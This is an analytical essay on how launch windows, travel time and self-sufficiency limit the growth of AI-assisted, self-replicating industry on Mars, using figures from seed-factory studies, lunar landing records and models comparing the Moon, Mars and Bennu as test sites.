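The company's one-tonne digger weighs about 3,700 newtons on Mars and can press down with half that force before its wheels lift. Pushing the 100-square-centimetre edge of its bucket into the loose sand takes 200 newtons. The cemented soil takes 10,000 newtons, more than five times what the digger can apply. A second design with narrow picks breaks the cemented soil, but loose sand runs between the picks.

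Bayes' rule shows what the existing data can add:

odds of loose sand after the data = odds before × (chance of these data if the ground is loose ÷ chance of these data if it is cemented)

The data would be the same whichever kind of ground is there, so the ratio in brackets is 1 and the odds don't change. Even after a million simulations confirmed that the bucket works in sand and fails in cemented soil, the company would still not know which design to send.

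A good reasoner may show that the ratio is not 1. Perhaps the steepness of a nearby pit wall, which nobody had thought to use, fits cemented soil much better. If that changes the odds from even to 9 to 1 in favor of cemented soil, the company should send the picks, and its risk of choosing wrongly falls from 50% to 10%. Because each mistake adds a 780-day wait, the average delay from a wrong choice falls from 390 days to 78. Very capable AI could shorten many projects in this way, but it could not reduce the remaining 10% risk without more evidence.

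### Ways to need fewer trips

The company can also avoid a repeat trip by sending a digger that can handle both kinds of ground, even if it doesn't know which kind it will find. The table assumes that the two kinds are equally likely and that such a digger would weigh 1.6 tonnes.

| Plan | Average mass sent | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Send one design, then the other if it fails | 1.5 t | 390 days |
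| Send both designs in the same window | 2 t | None |
| Send a single digger that handles either ground | 1.6 t | None |
| Send a 50 kg probe, then the right digger | 1.05 t | 780 days, or none if the digger was not ready earlier |

Sending variants together works well while the unknowns are few. Covering every combination of three yes-or-no unknowns takes eight designs, and ten unknowns take 1,024. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, an online answer that argues for fast progress, says that a superintelligence could run many experiments in parallel. This works only if the experiments can be chosen without the results of a long chain of earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* examines the same limit in AI research. In its model, if methods for working in parallel improve too slowly, automating research may raise the growth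 rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

Variants also share assumptions. If each of n designs has an independent chance p of working, but a flaw common to all of them has a chance c of stopping every one, the chance that at least one works is

(1 − c) × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

If there is a 30% chance that all the designs share a fatal flaw, and each otherwise has an independent 20% chance of working, sending ten designs gives a 62% chance that at least one works. Sending a thousand raises that chance only to 70%.

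A design that tolerates either case adds mass to every unit, but it can handle conditions that vary from place to place. OSIRIS-REx's arm had a spring that would give way at about 60 newtons to cushion a hard contact. Bennu's surface was so soft that the spring never moved, and the probe still collected its sample.

Cheap early probes save time only if they leave while the main machine is still in development. They can be very simple. *Mobilization of Unconsolidated Granular Material on Asteroid (101955) Bennu by Spacecraft Interaction* shows that a spacecraft can test loose ground without touching it, by firing its thrusters and recording which grains move. The plumes reached a far larger area than the sampling head did, and their pressure varied from place to place, so one firing can test a range of forces. This method measures the surface layer, though, and designing a digger also requires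 data from a metre down.

An experiment dropped 110 metres down a tower on Earth is weightless for about 4.7 seconds, and the drop tower in Bremen can double this by first throwing the experiment upwards. That would be long enough to repeat the first 0.7 seconds of the contact with Bennu, which gave Walsh and colleagues their answer. It is too short for grains to settle as they do on Bennu, where a stone takes about 16 seconds to fall one centimetre.

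A laboratory in low Earth orbit can run such experiments for weeks or months, without waiting for an interplanetary launch window. A drum half a metre in radius, turning once every eight minutes, would reproduce Bennu's gravity at its wall. Engineers could then watch how different mixtures of grains settle and how a digger moves through them. Both kinds of test improve the simulation, but they do not show which mixture covers a particular asteroid.

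### Building the next version on site

A workshop at the destination removes the need for a trip between versions. If the digger's bucket fails on cemented soil, a person or an AI designs new teeth, the workshop cuts them from stored metal, and the digger goes back to digging. Suppose making each new tool takes one week and testing it takes two. The next table compares this schedule with that of a team on Earth that uses every launch window.

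| Versions needed | From first version to last, with parts from Earth | With a workshop on Mars |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 780 days | 21 days |
| 3 | 1,560 days | 42 days |
| 10 | 7,020 days | 189 days |

Designers could stay on Earth, because a 44-minute exchange of messages hardly matters in a three-week cycle. An AI system designing on Mars could also work through the two-week communication pause at solar conjunction. With designers, tools and tests all on Mars, the whole iteration cycle would run there, much as it does in a good factory on Earth.

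Some small-scale manufacturing already happens in orbit. In 2014, NASA sent the design of a ratchet wrench to the International Space Station, where a printer made the wrench from plastic in about four hours. A European metal printer began making small steel parts there in 2024. Astronauts were present in both cases, and neither printer had to produce its own raw material.

Besides machine tools, the workshop on Mars would need microscopes, X-ray equipment and test rigs to find out why parts fail. Orion's engineers worked out why their heat shield had cracked by cutting it up and heating samples of it. The workshop would also need a stock of motors, bearings and computer chips, because the team would have to wait for Earth to send any part it could not make.

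Unlike a digger, a workshop that starts with imported metal can run indoors and does not depend on the strength of the local ground, so it makes sense to send it early, before anyone knows which digger will work. How quickly the workshop could grow into a factory depends on how many of its own parts it can make.

### Estimating how long AI would take

An estimate of how much AI could shorten this process would have to count design work and physical trials separately. In July 2026, Epoch AI published a call by JS Denain and Anson Ho for estimates of how long AI would take to develop specific technologies. It appeared in a newsletter that publishes its writers' own views. They think people have argued at length about how capable AI may become but hardly at all about how hard particular technologies are to develop.

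The paper cites two successes to answer the objection that such forecasts never work. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. The paper acknowledges choosing favourable examples. Both predictions relied on known physics, as the general relativity argument does, and neither required a measurement of unfamiliar ground.

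Denain and Ho respond to the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by arguing that doing so is unnecessary. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs could not, the calculation should show what stopped them.

Their one public example is Damon Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, which designs a minimal solar power system and calculates that it could double within weeks. Binder allows for "decades of engineering advances" and uses solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale. He calculates how fast the finished system could double, but not how long AI would take to develop it. A comment posted alongside Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), says that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but reveal little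 about how likely it is.

Nobody seems to have answered the call since. A month later, Binder (2026) argued in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year without further breakthroughs, so Binder has no development time to estimate. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* says that progress in some technologies may not speed up until enough physical infrastructure exists to run the experiments.

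Even if AI could design each version of a Mars digger in a day instead of a year, it would still be unclear how many successive versions would have to be tested on Mars, each using what was learned from earlier ones.

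## Growth models of self-replicating industry with travel delays

A factory on Mars that could build more factories would need few shipments from Earth, and its growth would depend mostly on how fast it copied itself. Several studies have modelled a seed factory, a first set of machines meant to make most of its own copies from local material. Their results depend mostly on the doubling time, which is how long the industry takes to double its productive mass, and on closure, which is the share of the factory's parts, by mass, that it can make itself.

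### NASA's 100-tonne lunar factory

In 1979, a NASA working group considered making a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tonnes of machinery. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the group calculated that this would take 6,000 years if the machines only made solar cells, but less than 20 if they first copied themselves.

A summer study in 1980 turned the idea into a rough design, published in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe how it would work. Robots use focused sunlight to melt lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs. Others dig up soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which extracts useful elements. Machines cast and cut parts, which assembly robots put together under a roof of solar cells. The seed takes a year to set up and then makes 100 tonnes of its own components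 a year.

If every factory spends a year building one copy, the time in years to reach N factories is

T = 1 + log₂ N

After ten years there would be 512 factories, with a total mass of about 51,000 tonnes. If each new machine were instead put to work as soon as it was finished, the doubling time would fall to about eight months, and after ten years the industry would make about a million tonnes a year.

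Freitas and Zachary assumed the one-year copying time as a trial value, then checked that it was consistent with rough estimates of the machines' mass and power.

They examined closure in more detail, by calculating how much soil the factory must process to get enough of each element:

soil needed per kilogram of factory = element's share of the factory ÷ (its share of the soil × the share that the plant extracts)

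The element that is hardest to obtain determines the total. The table gives their results for three assumptions about what the factory consists of.

| Composition based on | Elements needed | Soil per kg of factory for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| All materials used by US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average consumption of non-fuel minerals | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 kg |

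In all three cases, 2 to 14 kg of soil is enough for more than 90% closure. The last few per cent require far more digging, so Freitas and Zachary suggest that it may be cheaper to import them as "vitamin parts", such as computer chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. The calculation covers only raw materials. A factory with plenty of silicon cannot make a chip without the right machines, and those machines add to the mass it has to copy.

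### Starting smaller

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2012) models an industry that starts with 7.7 tonnes of equipment on the Moon, including excavators, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three assembly robots. This equipment makes cruder machines because it cannot copy itself. The new machines are made from poor alloys and have to be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same work. Later generations, two years apart in the main case, make better materials and more of their own electronics, from 90% to 95%, 99% and finally 100%.

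If the printers run at full speed, the industry needs a total of 41 tonnes landed from Earth and reaches 40,000 tonnes by the last generation. At half speed, it needs 12 tonnes but reaches only 156 tonnes. The team assumes that after full closure the industry triples every year, a doubling time of about 7.6 months.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Cutting the share of time in sunlight from 70% to 40% reduces growth more than tenfold. If the robots take three times as long to assemble each machine, Earth has to land about 83 tonnes, although a slower schedule would avoid this. If the lunar industry never makes its own chips, the mass Earth must launch grows exponentially along with it.

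Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, propose a 70 kg probe that lands on asteroids and prints copies of its metal parts. It can make 47 kg of each copy. The other 23 kg, mostly electronics and solar cells, come from Earth with the first probe. A probe without the mining and printing equipment would weigh 25 kg, so each copy saves very little launch mass. They estimate that the self-copying probe becomes cheaper to launch after about 17 copies, or after four if it could make 90% of its mass.

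The supply of imported parts also limits the number of probes. A probe that leaves with parts for 17 copies can lead to a population of at most 18, including itself, whether each copy takes a month or ten years to build.

### How fast robots might multiply on Earth

Davidson and Hadshar, in a research note for Forethought, estimate how fast robots could multiply on Earth once AI can control them as well as people control their bodies. In 2022, US manufacturing produced about half the value of its physical capital, so at that rate it would take about two years to reproduce that capital. They expect AI to make factories two to four times as productive, which gives a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

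Their second method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. Working day and night, it might do work worth $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. Adding the cost of new factories, which would be higher if companies built them in a hurry, raises the estimate to between one and two years. Replacing human engineers and managers with AI lowers it to about a year. They describe the note as rough, and its appendix ends with a wider estimate of "a few years".

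This figure is for an industry that can buy anything the world's economy makes. A Mars factory with the same robots would have to make those supplies itself or import them.

### If only the seed travels

None of these models includes launch windows. To add them, suppose that a 100-tonne seed flies to Mars and can make everything it needs from local material. It must double about 23 times to grow to a billion tonnes. The wait for a launch window averages 390 days and the flight takes 259 days, for a total of 1.8 years.

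| Doubling time | Time to grow | Wait and flight | Share spent waiting and flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 23 years | 1.8 years | 7% |
| 6 months | 12 years | 1.8 years | 13% |
| 1 month | 1.9 years | 1.8 years | 48% |
| 1 week | 0.4 years | 1.8 years | 80% |

Travel time matters little if the industry doubles every year, but if it doubles every month, the trip takes about as long as all the growth that follows.

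Sending a replacement from Earth for a failed seed adds at least 780 days. This lengthens the slow industry's schedule by less than a tenth, but more than doubles the growth time of the fast one. The advantage of a heavier seed also depends on the doubling time. With annual doubling, a team could wait one window longer to send a seed five times as heavy and still come out slightly ahead. With monthly doubling, it should send whatever is ready, since a working seed would grow about 50-million-fold by the next window.

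### If every new machine travels

An industry can reach full closure while relying on more than one location. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a lunar factory that needs some asteroid material to make all of its parts. An industry might also build machines at one site for use at another, so each machine spends time in transit before it produces anything.

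Let r be the growth rate without travel and T the travel time. The machines that start work today left their factory a time T ago, when the industry was smaller. If the industry grows at a steady rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gT), so

g = r × e^(−gT)

The doubling time is 0.69 ÷ g. The table gives the results for a 259-day trip. The last column assumes that finished machines must wait to leave together every 780 days.

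| Doubling time without travel | Leaving on any day | Leaving only every 780 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 1 month | 4 months | 7 months |
| 1 week | 2.5 months | 4.5 months |

Travel delays slow a fast-growing industry proportionally much more than a slow-growing one. Even if machines could leave on any day, growing from 100 tonnes to a billion would take 33 years with travel instead of 23 without it if the industry doubled annually, and eight years instead of two if it doubled monthly. The growth time has no fixed minimum, but speeding up the factories shortens it less and less. If machines were copied in a week instead of a month, about four times as fast, the industry would grow less than twice as fast.

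Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* includes a similar delay in its model of taking Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the Sun. The process starts with one square kilometre of collectors, which turn a third of the sunlight they receive into electricity. A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, and half of the material becomes new collectors, which start working five years later. In the model, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of the material is removed in the last four.

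If the collectors weigh 1 kg per square metre, a square kilometre of them could lift enough material to double its own area in about 17 hours. With the five-year delay, the equation gives a doubling time of almost seven months. Turning half of Mercury into collectors then takes about 33 years, nearly all of it because of the delay. This is close to the published schedule.

Heat is probably a harder limit on this plan. The nine-tenths of the power that does not lift material would mostly turn into heat. If all of that heat stayed on Mercury while machines dismantled the planet over four years, the surface would have to reach about 15,000 kelvin to radiate it away. Even a thousandth of the heat would keep the ground at about 2,700 kelvin, hot enough to melt rock. Mining cold asteroids instead would spread the heat over many bodies, but the whole asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass.

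### If some parts come from Earth

A Mars factory that can't make all of its own parts needs imports for every copy it builds. Launch windows open about every 780 days, so each cargo has to include enough parts for all the growth until the next one arrives. In that time, an industry grows about fourfold if it doubles every year, and about 50-million-fold if it doubles every month.

Suppose a 100-tonne seed factory can make 95% of its own mass. If it doubles every year, it adds about 340 tonnes before the next launch window and needs 17 tonnes of imported parts, which is easy to supply. Each later cargo has to be about four times as large as the one before. If it doubles every month, it could use 260 million tonnes of imported parts before the next fleet arrives.

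The imports eventually reach the limit of what Earth can send. The table shows how much industry Handmer's imagined Starship fleet could support at 200,000 tonnes per launch window, however fast the factories can copy themselves.

| Closure | New industry per window | Time to add a billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 million t | 2,100 years |
| 95% | 4 million t | 530 years |
| 99% | 20 million t | 110 years |
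| 99.9% | 200 million t | 11 years |
| 99.99% | 2 billion t | Within one window |

At 95% closure and annual doubling, the industry would reach this limit at about 1.2 million tonnes, after 13 or 14 years. It would then add the same amount in every window instead of doubling. A factory with full closure that doubled only every two years would reach a billion tonnes in about 47 years, so planners who want a very large industry should accept much slower copying in return for full closure.

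Imports are the better choice for a small industry, because making the last few per cent locally would require chip factories and other heavy equipment, which would first have to come from Earth. Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, reads the 1980 study as assuming only 80% closure, with 20% of each new factory coming from Earth. On that reading, a complete seed would weigh more than 100 tonnes. The staged plan by Metzger and colleagues tries to avoid both problems by importing electronics while the industry is small and making them locally before it becomes large.

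Closure also has to cover labour and knowledge. Ellery (2016), in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, considers nearly complete closure of matter, energy and information the most critical issue for such machines. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) describes factories on the Moon that people control from Earth, and factories on Mars, on Mercury and in the asteroid belt that need a crew of astronauts. If the crew has to grow with the factory, more people must be brought in, and their arrival depends on launch windows. Knowledge is easier to import because it can be sent by radio.

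### Whether factories could double that fast

No machine has yet copied itself from raw material, and existing self-copying machines assemble their copies from ready-made parts, according to Borgue and Hein. Freitas and Zachary acknowledge that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. If that minimum is 10,000 tonnes instead of 100, the seed would be a hundred times as hard to deliver.

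Manufacturing speed also limits growth. When Metzger and colleagues did their modelling, commercial 3D printers made 0.10 to 0.15 kg of parts an hour. A 300 kg printer that makes 0.1 kg an hour and runs 70% of the time needs about six months to produce its own mass (the paper gives three), and it also has to make parts for all the other machines. At such speeds, each generation could take as long as ten years. The team proposes printing moulds and casting metal parts in them, which it expects to raise output to 1 kg an hour.

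Power limits how far the copying time can fall below a year. NASA's seed factory produces about 1.7 megawatts, which over a year comes to roughly 540 megajoules per kilogram of output. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium on Earth takes about a tenth as much electricity, so a one-year copying time looks feasible. Copying in a month with the same processes would take about 20 megawatts. The entire factory could then weigh no more than about 5 kg per kilowatt, which is a demanding target even for a spacecraft's power system alone. More efficient processes would loosen this limit.

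The simple growth formulas also leave out wear. If machines last five years on average, a factory that would otherwise double in a year takes 1.4 years. If they last 17 months, they fail as fast as the factory replaces them, and the industry stops growing. Metzger warns that his team's model may be "far too simplistic" if hardware fails and nobody is there to repair it, so he recommends starting beside a crewed outpost.

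Davidson and Hadshar expect doubling times to eventually fall to days or weeks. They point out that fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so complex physical things can multiply that fast. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence, because nobody knows whether the analogy holds for machines. A factory on Mars would also have to start from rock, without the ready-made food that a rat gets from other organisms.

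Doubling times of a year or two have better precedents. According to the Forethought note, the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years, although the number of robots worldwide most recently took six years to double. Metzger cites a Japanese factory in which robots built about 50 robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. Machines can do much of the assembly in such factories, but the factories depend on outside suppliers for chips and other parts.

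Optimists also argue that growth would speed up as manufacturers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from past cost reductions in other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. If an industry starts with a one-year doubling time and its growth rate doubles after every three doublings, it completes 23 doublings in about six years instead of 23 years. The 1.8 years of waiting and flying are then almost a quarter of the total time. Manufacturers could gain much of that experience in factories on Earth, so the first seed sent to Mars could be a mature design.

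The 1980 team proposed to start on Earth too. In its first stage, a computer and robot arms would assemble another computer and set of arms from finished components. Later stages would start from smaller and smaller parts, until the robots also built the machines that make the parts. NASA's new leadership chose not to fund the plan after Administrator Robert Frosch, its main supporter, left in 1981. Such a programme could measure closure, wear and copying time without waiting for a launch window.

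## The Moon as a place to test first

If a machine fails on the Moon, the next trip could begin within days, whereas its makers would have to wait for a launch window to send a better one to Mars. Musk gave this as his reason when he announced on 8 February 2026 that SpaceX would build a city on the Moon before one on Mars. SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) quotes his figures of a launch opportunity every 10 days and a 2-day trip for the Moon, compared with one every 26 months and a 6-month trip for Mars. He thought the lunar city might take less than 10 years and the Martian one more than 20.

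In May 2025, Musk planned to send the first Starships to Mars in 2026 and 500 in 2033. He now expects to start building a Mars city in 5 to 7 years, although SpaceX's *Mars & Beyond* offers cargo flights there from 2028 at the earliest. SpaceX aims to land an uncrewed Starship on the Moon in late 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *NASA: Starship to dock with Orion in Earth orbit*. NASA hopes to land astronauts there in 2028, though it was aiming for 2024 when it chose Starship in 2021.

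The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania* (2026) replies that the Moon has always been quicker to reach, and that SpaceX used to disregard this advantage. The company's business had since changed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, had bought Musk's AI company xAI, and wanted to put data centres in orbit, and Musk hopes to build these on the Moon eventually. These changes may explain his timing, but they do not show that he is wrong about the Moon. Whether he is right depends on how much of the iteration cycle goes to waiting and travel.

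### Routes and launch dates

A ship following the half-ellipse from low Earth orbit to the Moon takes about five days. It needs about 3.1 km/s to leave Earth orbit and at least 2.5 km/s to land. By a rough calculation, a two-day trip needs 0.1 km/s more at departure and, because the ship arrives faster, another 0.4 km/s to stop. With a specific impulse of 380 seconds, saving those three days reduces the mass landed by about 12%.

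A rocket that flies straight from its launch pad can leave on almost any day, because Earth's rotation brings the pad into a suitable position. A Starship has to refuel in Earth orbit first, and it can leave cheaply only if the Moon will be in the plane of that orbit when it arrives. The Moon moves about 13 degrees a day eastwards, while Earth's bulge turns the plane of a low orbit 5 to 7 degrees a day westwards. The Moon crosses the plane twice per relative turn, so the average interval is

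180 degrees ÷ (13 + 5 to 7 degrees a day) = 9 to 10 days

This is probably where Musk's 10 days come from, though he did not explain the figure.

Sunlight is often a tighter limit. Most landers run on solar power, and a landing site gets about two weeks of daylight and then two weeks of night. A team that wants the longest possible working time lands soon after sunrise, which comes once every 29.5 Earth days.

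Near the poles, hills can shade a site for much of the year. China's Chang'e-7 was ready to leave for the south pole in August 2026 when a storm approached. *Chang'e 7 Moon Mission Delayed by One Month* (Jack C., 2026) reports that officials first told foreign partners to expect a launch in September. China then ruled out the rest of that year's window. *What Delayed China's Moon Mission?* (David, 2026) cites an estimate by the broadcaster CGTN that the site has about 100 days of favourable light a year, and that openings do not come every month. Officials have not fully explained the long delay, so lighting may not be the only cause.

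Slower routes to the Moon save propellant. In *Survey of Ballistic Lunar Transfers to Near Rectilinear Halo Orbit*, Parrish, Kayser and colleagues studied trips to the elongated lunar orbit once planned for Gateway. The spacecraft first flies 1 to 2 million kilometres from Earth, where the Sun's gravity reshapes its orbit so that it falls back only as far as the Moon's orbit. It arrives slowly and needs 50 to 150 metres per second of delta-v after launch, compared with 350 to 550 on a direct flight. Small engine burns along the way allow departures every day.

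However, the trip takes 12 to 20 weeks. If a company sent a lander by this route every 10 days, 8 to 14 more would leave before the first one arrived, and they might all have the same fault.

### Twelve landing attempts

Spacecraft tried to land on the Moon 12 times between January 2019 and June 2025.

| Date | Lander | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2019 | Chang'e-4 | China | Landed on the far side |
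| Apr 2019 | Beresheet | SpaceIL (Israel) | Crashed |
| Sep 2019 | Vikram | India | Crashed |
| Dec 2020 | Chang'e-5 | China | Landed and returned samples |
| Apr 2023 | Hakuto-R Mission 1 | ispace (Japan) | Crashed |
| Aug 2023 | Chandrayaan-3 | India | Landed |
| Jan 2024 | SLIM | Japan | Landed on its nose, worked intermittently |
| Feb 2024 | IM-1 | Intuitive Machines (US) | Tipped over, worked for about a week |
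| Jun 2024 | Chang'e-6 | China | Landed and returned samples |
| Mar 2025 | Blue Ghost 1 | Firefly (US) | Landed |
| Mar 2025 | IM-2 | Intuitive Machines (US) | Tipped over, worked for less than a day |
| Jun 2025 | Resilience | ispace (Japan) | Crashed |

Other missions, including Russia's Luna-25 in August 2023 and the American Peregrine in January 2024, failed before they could attempt a landing. *Can Russia make a lunar comeback in 2028?* (David, 2026) describes Russia's next lunar spacecraft, an orbiter, as a mission for the end of the decade.

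The time between one operator's successive attempts is a better guide to the iteration cycle than the total.

| Operator | Attempts | Gap | Flight time of the second lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive Machines | Feb 2024, Mar 2025 | 12 months | 8 days |
| China | Jan 2019, Dec 2020 | 23 months | 8 days |
| ispace | Apr 2023, Jun 2025 | 25 months | 141 days |
| China | Dec 2020, Jun 2024 | 42 months | 29 days |
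| India | Sep 2019, Aug 2023 | 47 months | 40 days |

The median gap is 25 months, almost the same as the interval between launch windows to Mars. ispace's two landing attempts were 772 days apart, compared with 780 days between Mars windows. The second flight took up less than a fifth of that time, even though ispace had chosen a slow route to save propellant. Blue Ghost 1 left on the same rocket and landed after 46 days.

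Raising money, recovering from rocket failures and building landers took up most of the time. SpaceIL's main donors withdrew in 2023, so it has not made a second attempt. Chang'e-5 was due to fly in 2017, but a rocket of the same type failed that summer, and China needed three years to fix the engine, test the rocket and launch the mission.

The delays of 2026 have similar causes. NASA had hoped four private landers would launch that year under Commercial Lunar Payload Services, a programme that buys space on them for NASA's instruments. *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026) reported in late October that none had left. Firefly's second lander still had no engines. Blue Origin's was waiting for the New Glenn rocket, which had exploded in a ground test in May. The blast destroyed the launch site, according to KSL's *The most complicated launch campaign ever* (2026). Jspace News'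 *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) still gave late 2026 as the launch date for Griffin-1, but a NASA slide cited by Foust listed January 2027 at the earliest.

A second attempt did not always go better. India succeeded with Chandrayaan-3 after giving it stronger legs, more propellant and a larger landing area than Vikram had. But both ispace landers misjudged their height, for different reasons, and both Intuitive Machines landers had trouble with their laser rangefinders. Some of these faults might have shown up in more thorough tests on Earth, where another try would have taken days.

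### When the 10 days would matter

To use every 10-day opportunity, a company would need a stock of finished landers and enough rockets to launch them. Musk estimates that each lunar Starship will need six to eight refuelling flights. That makes seven to nine launches per ship, which would take 25 to 32 days at the two launches a week he hopes for. To send a ship every 10 days, SpaceX would have to launch almost daily, or more than twice a day if each ship needs 22 refuelling flights. Thomas reports that Blue Origin's crewed lander needs only four launches and no refuelling in orbit. However, it also requires a rocket that flies often.

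The landers would also have to survive the lunar night or work at sites with different lighting. Teams would have to diagnose each failure and correct the next machine within about a week. In that time they could correct many software faults, but only those hardware faults that a workshop can fix on a finished lander.

The Soviet Union came closest to this pace. Between March and June 1965, it launched four landers of the same type, 29 or 30 days apart. All four failed, and so did two more that autumn and winter. The next lander, Luna 9, was the twelfth launch of the series and made the first soft landing on the Moon in February 1966. A government with a production line and plenty of money could therefore launch about once per lunar day, even with 1960s technology.

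The next table shows how the Moon's advantage depends on the working time between one machine's arrival and its successor's launch. It assumes Musk's 10-day launch interval and 2-day trip for the Moon, and a 259-day trip for Mars.

| Working time | Between launches to the Moon | Between launches to Mars | Mars ÷ Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 days | 780 days | 78 |
| 1 month | 40 days | 780 days | 20 |
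| 1 year | 370 days | 780 days | 2.1 |
| 3 years | 1,100 days | 1,560 days | 1.4 |

At the pace of recent lunar landers, testing on the Moon is at most about twice as fast as testing on Mars. If better design tools and automated factories cut the working time to a month, testing on the Moon becomes twenty times as fast, because a Mars team still has to wait for the next launch window.

NASA's current plan makes little use of the chance to repeat tests quickly. It requires each company's lander to make only one uncrewed landing before astronauts fly on it, and The Vanguard USA reports that NASA's safety panel has raised concerns about this.

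### Which lessons carry over

Learning quickly on the Moon helps a Mars or asteroid programme only if the same faults would appear at the destination. Bennu is the table's example of a small asteroid. The temperatures in the table are approximate, and the Moon's are for its equator.

| | Moon | Mars | Bennu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity, compared with Earth's | 17% | 38% | 0.0008% |
| Atmosphere | Almost none | Thin carbon dioxide | None |
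| Temperature | 120 to −130 °C | 20 to −150 °C | 110 to −70 °C |
| Day and night together | 29.5 Earth days | 24.7 hours | 4.3 hours |
| Ground | Sharp, clinging dust over dense soil | Dust, sand and crusts, with reactive salts | Loose rubble with almost no cohesion |
| Water | Ice in dark polar craters, amount uncertain | Ice underground in many regions | Bound in clay minerals |
| Landing | Engines all the way down | Heat shield, then engines, often with a parachute | Slow approach, then a touch or an anchor |

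Power equipment should carry over well from the Moon to Mars. A reactor, its controls and the cables between machines do much the same job in both places, although Martian dust would settle on the radiators. But a solar plant built for the Moon would have far more battery storage than Mars requires, because keeping a 10-kilowatt plant running through the night takes about 3,500 kilowatt-hours on the Moon and about 120 on Mars.

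For digging, the control software transfers better than the tools. A program that detects a jammed bucket, backs off and tries a shallower cut should be useful wherever the digger can hold its position. A one-tonne digger weighs about 1,600 newtons on the Moon and 3,700 on Mars, so one that can push hard enough on the Moon will have more than enough force on Mars in similar soil, though its frame must bear larger loads. On the asteroid Bennu, it could hardly push down because gravity is so weak.

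Apollo engineers improved a drill between flights. In 1971, Apollo 15's drill stopped at about half its planned depth of 3 metres, partly because joints in its stem blocked the grooves that carried the dense soil upwards. Engineers redesigned the stem, and nine months later Apollo 16's drill reached full depth. That experience would not have prevented the failure of InSight's mole on Mars, which stalled because the soil gripped it too little.

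Repair may be the most useful thing to practise. A lunar plant would show how often seals and bearings wear out in dust, which spare parts it needs, and whether one robot can replace another's motor. The wear rates would differ on Mars, but the methods and many of the parts could stay the same. But people on Earth can steer lunar robots, so a lunar plant could run for years without the autonomy that a Martian one needs. Its operators could test whether it has that autonomy by adding a 40-minute delay to their commands.

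Engineers cannot test a Mars landing on the Moon, which has no air to slow a ship. SpaceX expects Starship to enter the Martian atmosphere at 7.5 km/s and to meet harsher conditions there because of the higher level of atomic oxygen. Returning from Earth orbit is a closer test because the ship enters the atmosphere at about the same speed, and it doesn't require a trip to the Moon. The Moon also lacks large quantities of carbon dioxide, which a fuel plant on Mars would combine with hydrogen to make methane for the return trip. Engineers can test that chemistry in a chamber on Earth.

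### The case for going directly

The aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin, a long-standing advocate of settling Mars, called Musk's announcement "nonsense". The Space Review quotes him objecting that the Moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city and that propulsion makes the plan harder. Musk accepts part of this, saying that SpaceX would still launch to Mars directly from Earth because fuel is relatively scarce on the Moon.

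Landing on the Moon also takes more propellant than landing on Mars, because on the Moon the ship's engines have to do all the braking. A slow trip from Earth orbit to the surface of Mars takes a change in velocity of about 4.1 km/s, while a trip to the surface of the Moon takes at least 5.6 km/s. A ship that weighs 1,000 tonnes before departure and 100 tonnes empty could land about 120 tonnes of cargo on the Moon, compared with 236 tonnes on Mars.

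Suppose, though, that a Mars machine has ten faults that tests on Earth cannot reveal, and that each appears only after the previous one is fixed. Finding and fixing all ten on Mars, at one per launch window, takes 21 years. The next table shows the total time if the team first fixes the faults that also appear on the Moon.

| Faults that also appear on the Moon | With a year of working time | With a month of working time |
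|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 19 years | 17 years |
| 5 of 10 | 16 years | 11 years |
| 8 of 10 | 12 years | 5 years |

Nobody knows which row is realistic, and the answer probably differs between a generator and a drill. The table also leaves out the time needed to fix faults that matter only on the Moon, such as batteries that fail during its long night. Even in the most favourable case, two faults remain for Mars, and they take up more than four of the five years.

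A programme that waited 5 to 7 years before sending anything to Mars would therefore miss two or three chances to find those faults. It could avoid this by sending small probes and test machines to Mars in each launch window while it developed the main plant on the Moon. This would cost more, but neither effort would delay the other.

The Moon is a poorer substitute for an asteroid. Its gravity is about 20,000 times as strong as Bennu's, so engineers would learn almost nothing from a lunar test about how to anchor a digger or catch the material that floats away. They can study those problems better in Earth orbit, and then on one of the many asteroids with an open launch window.
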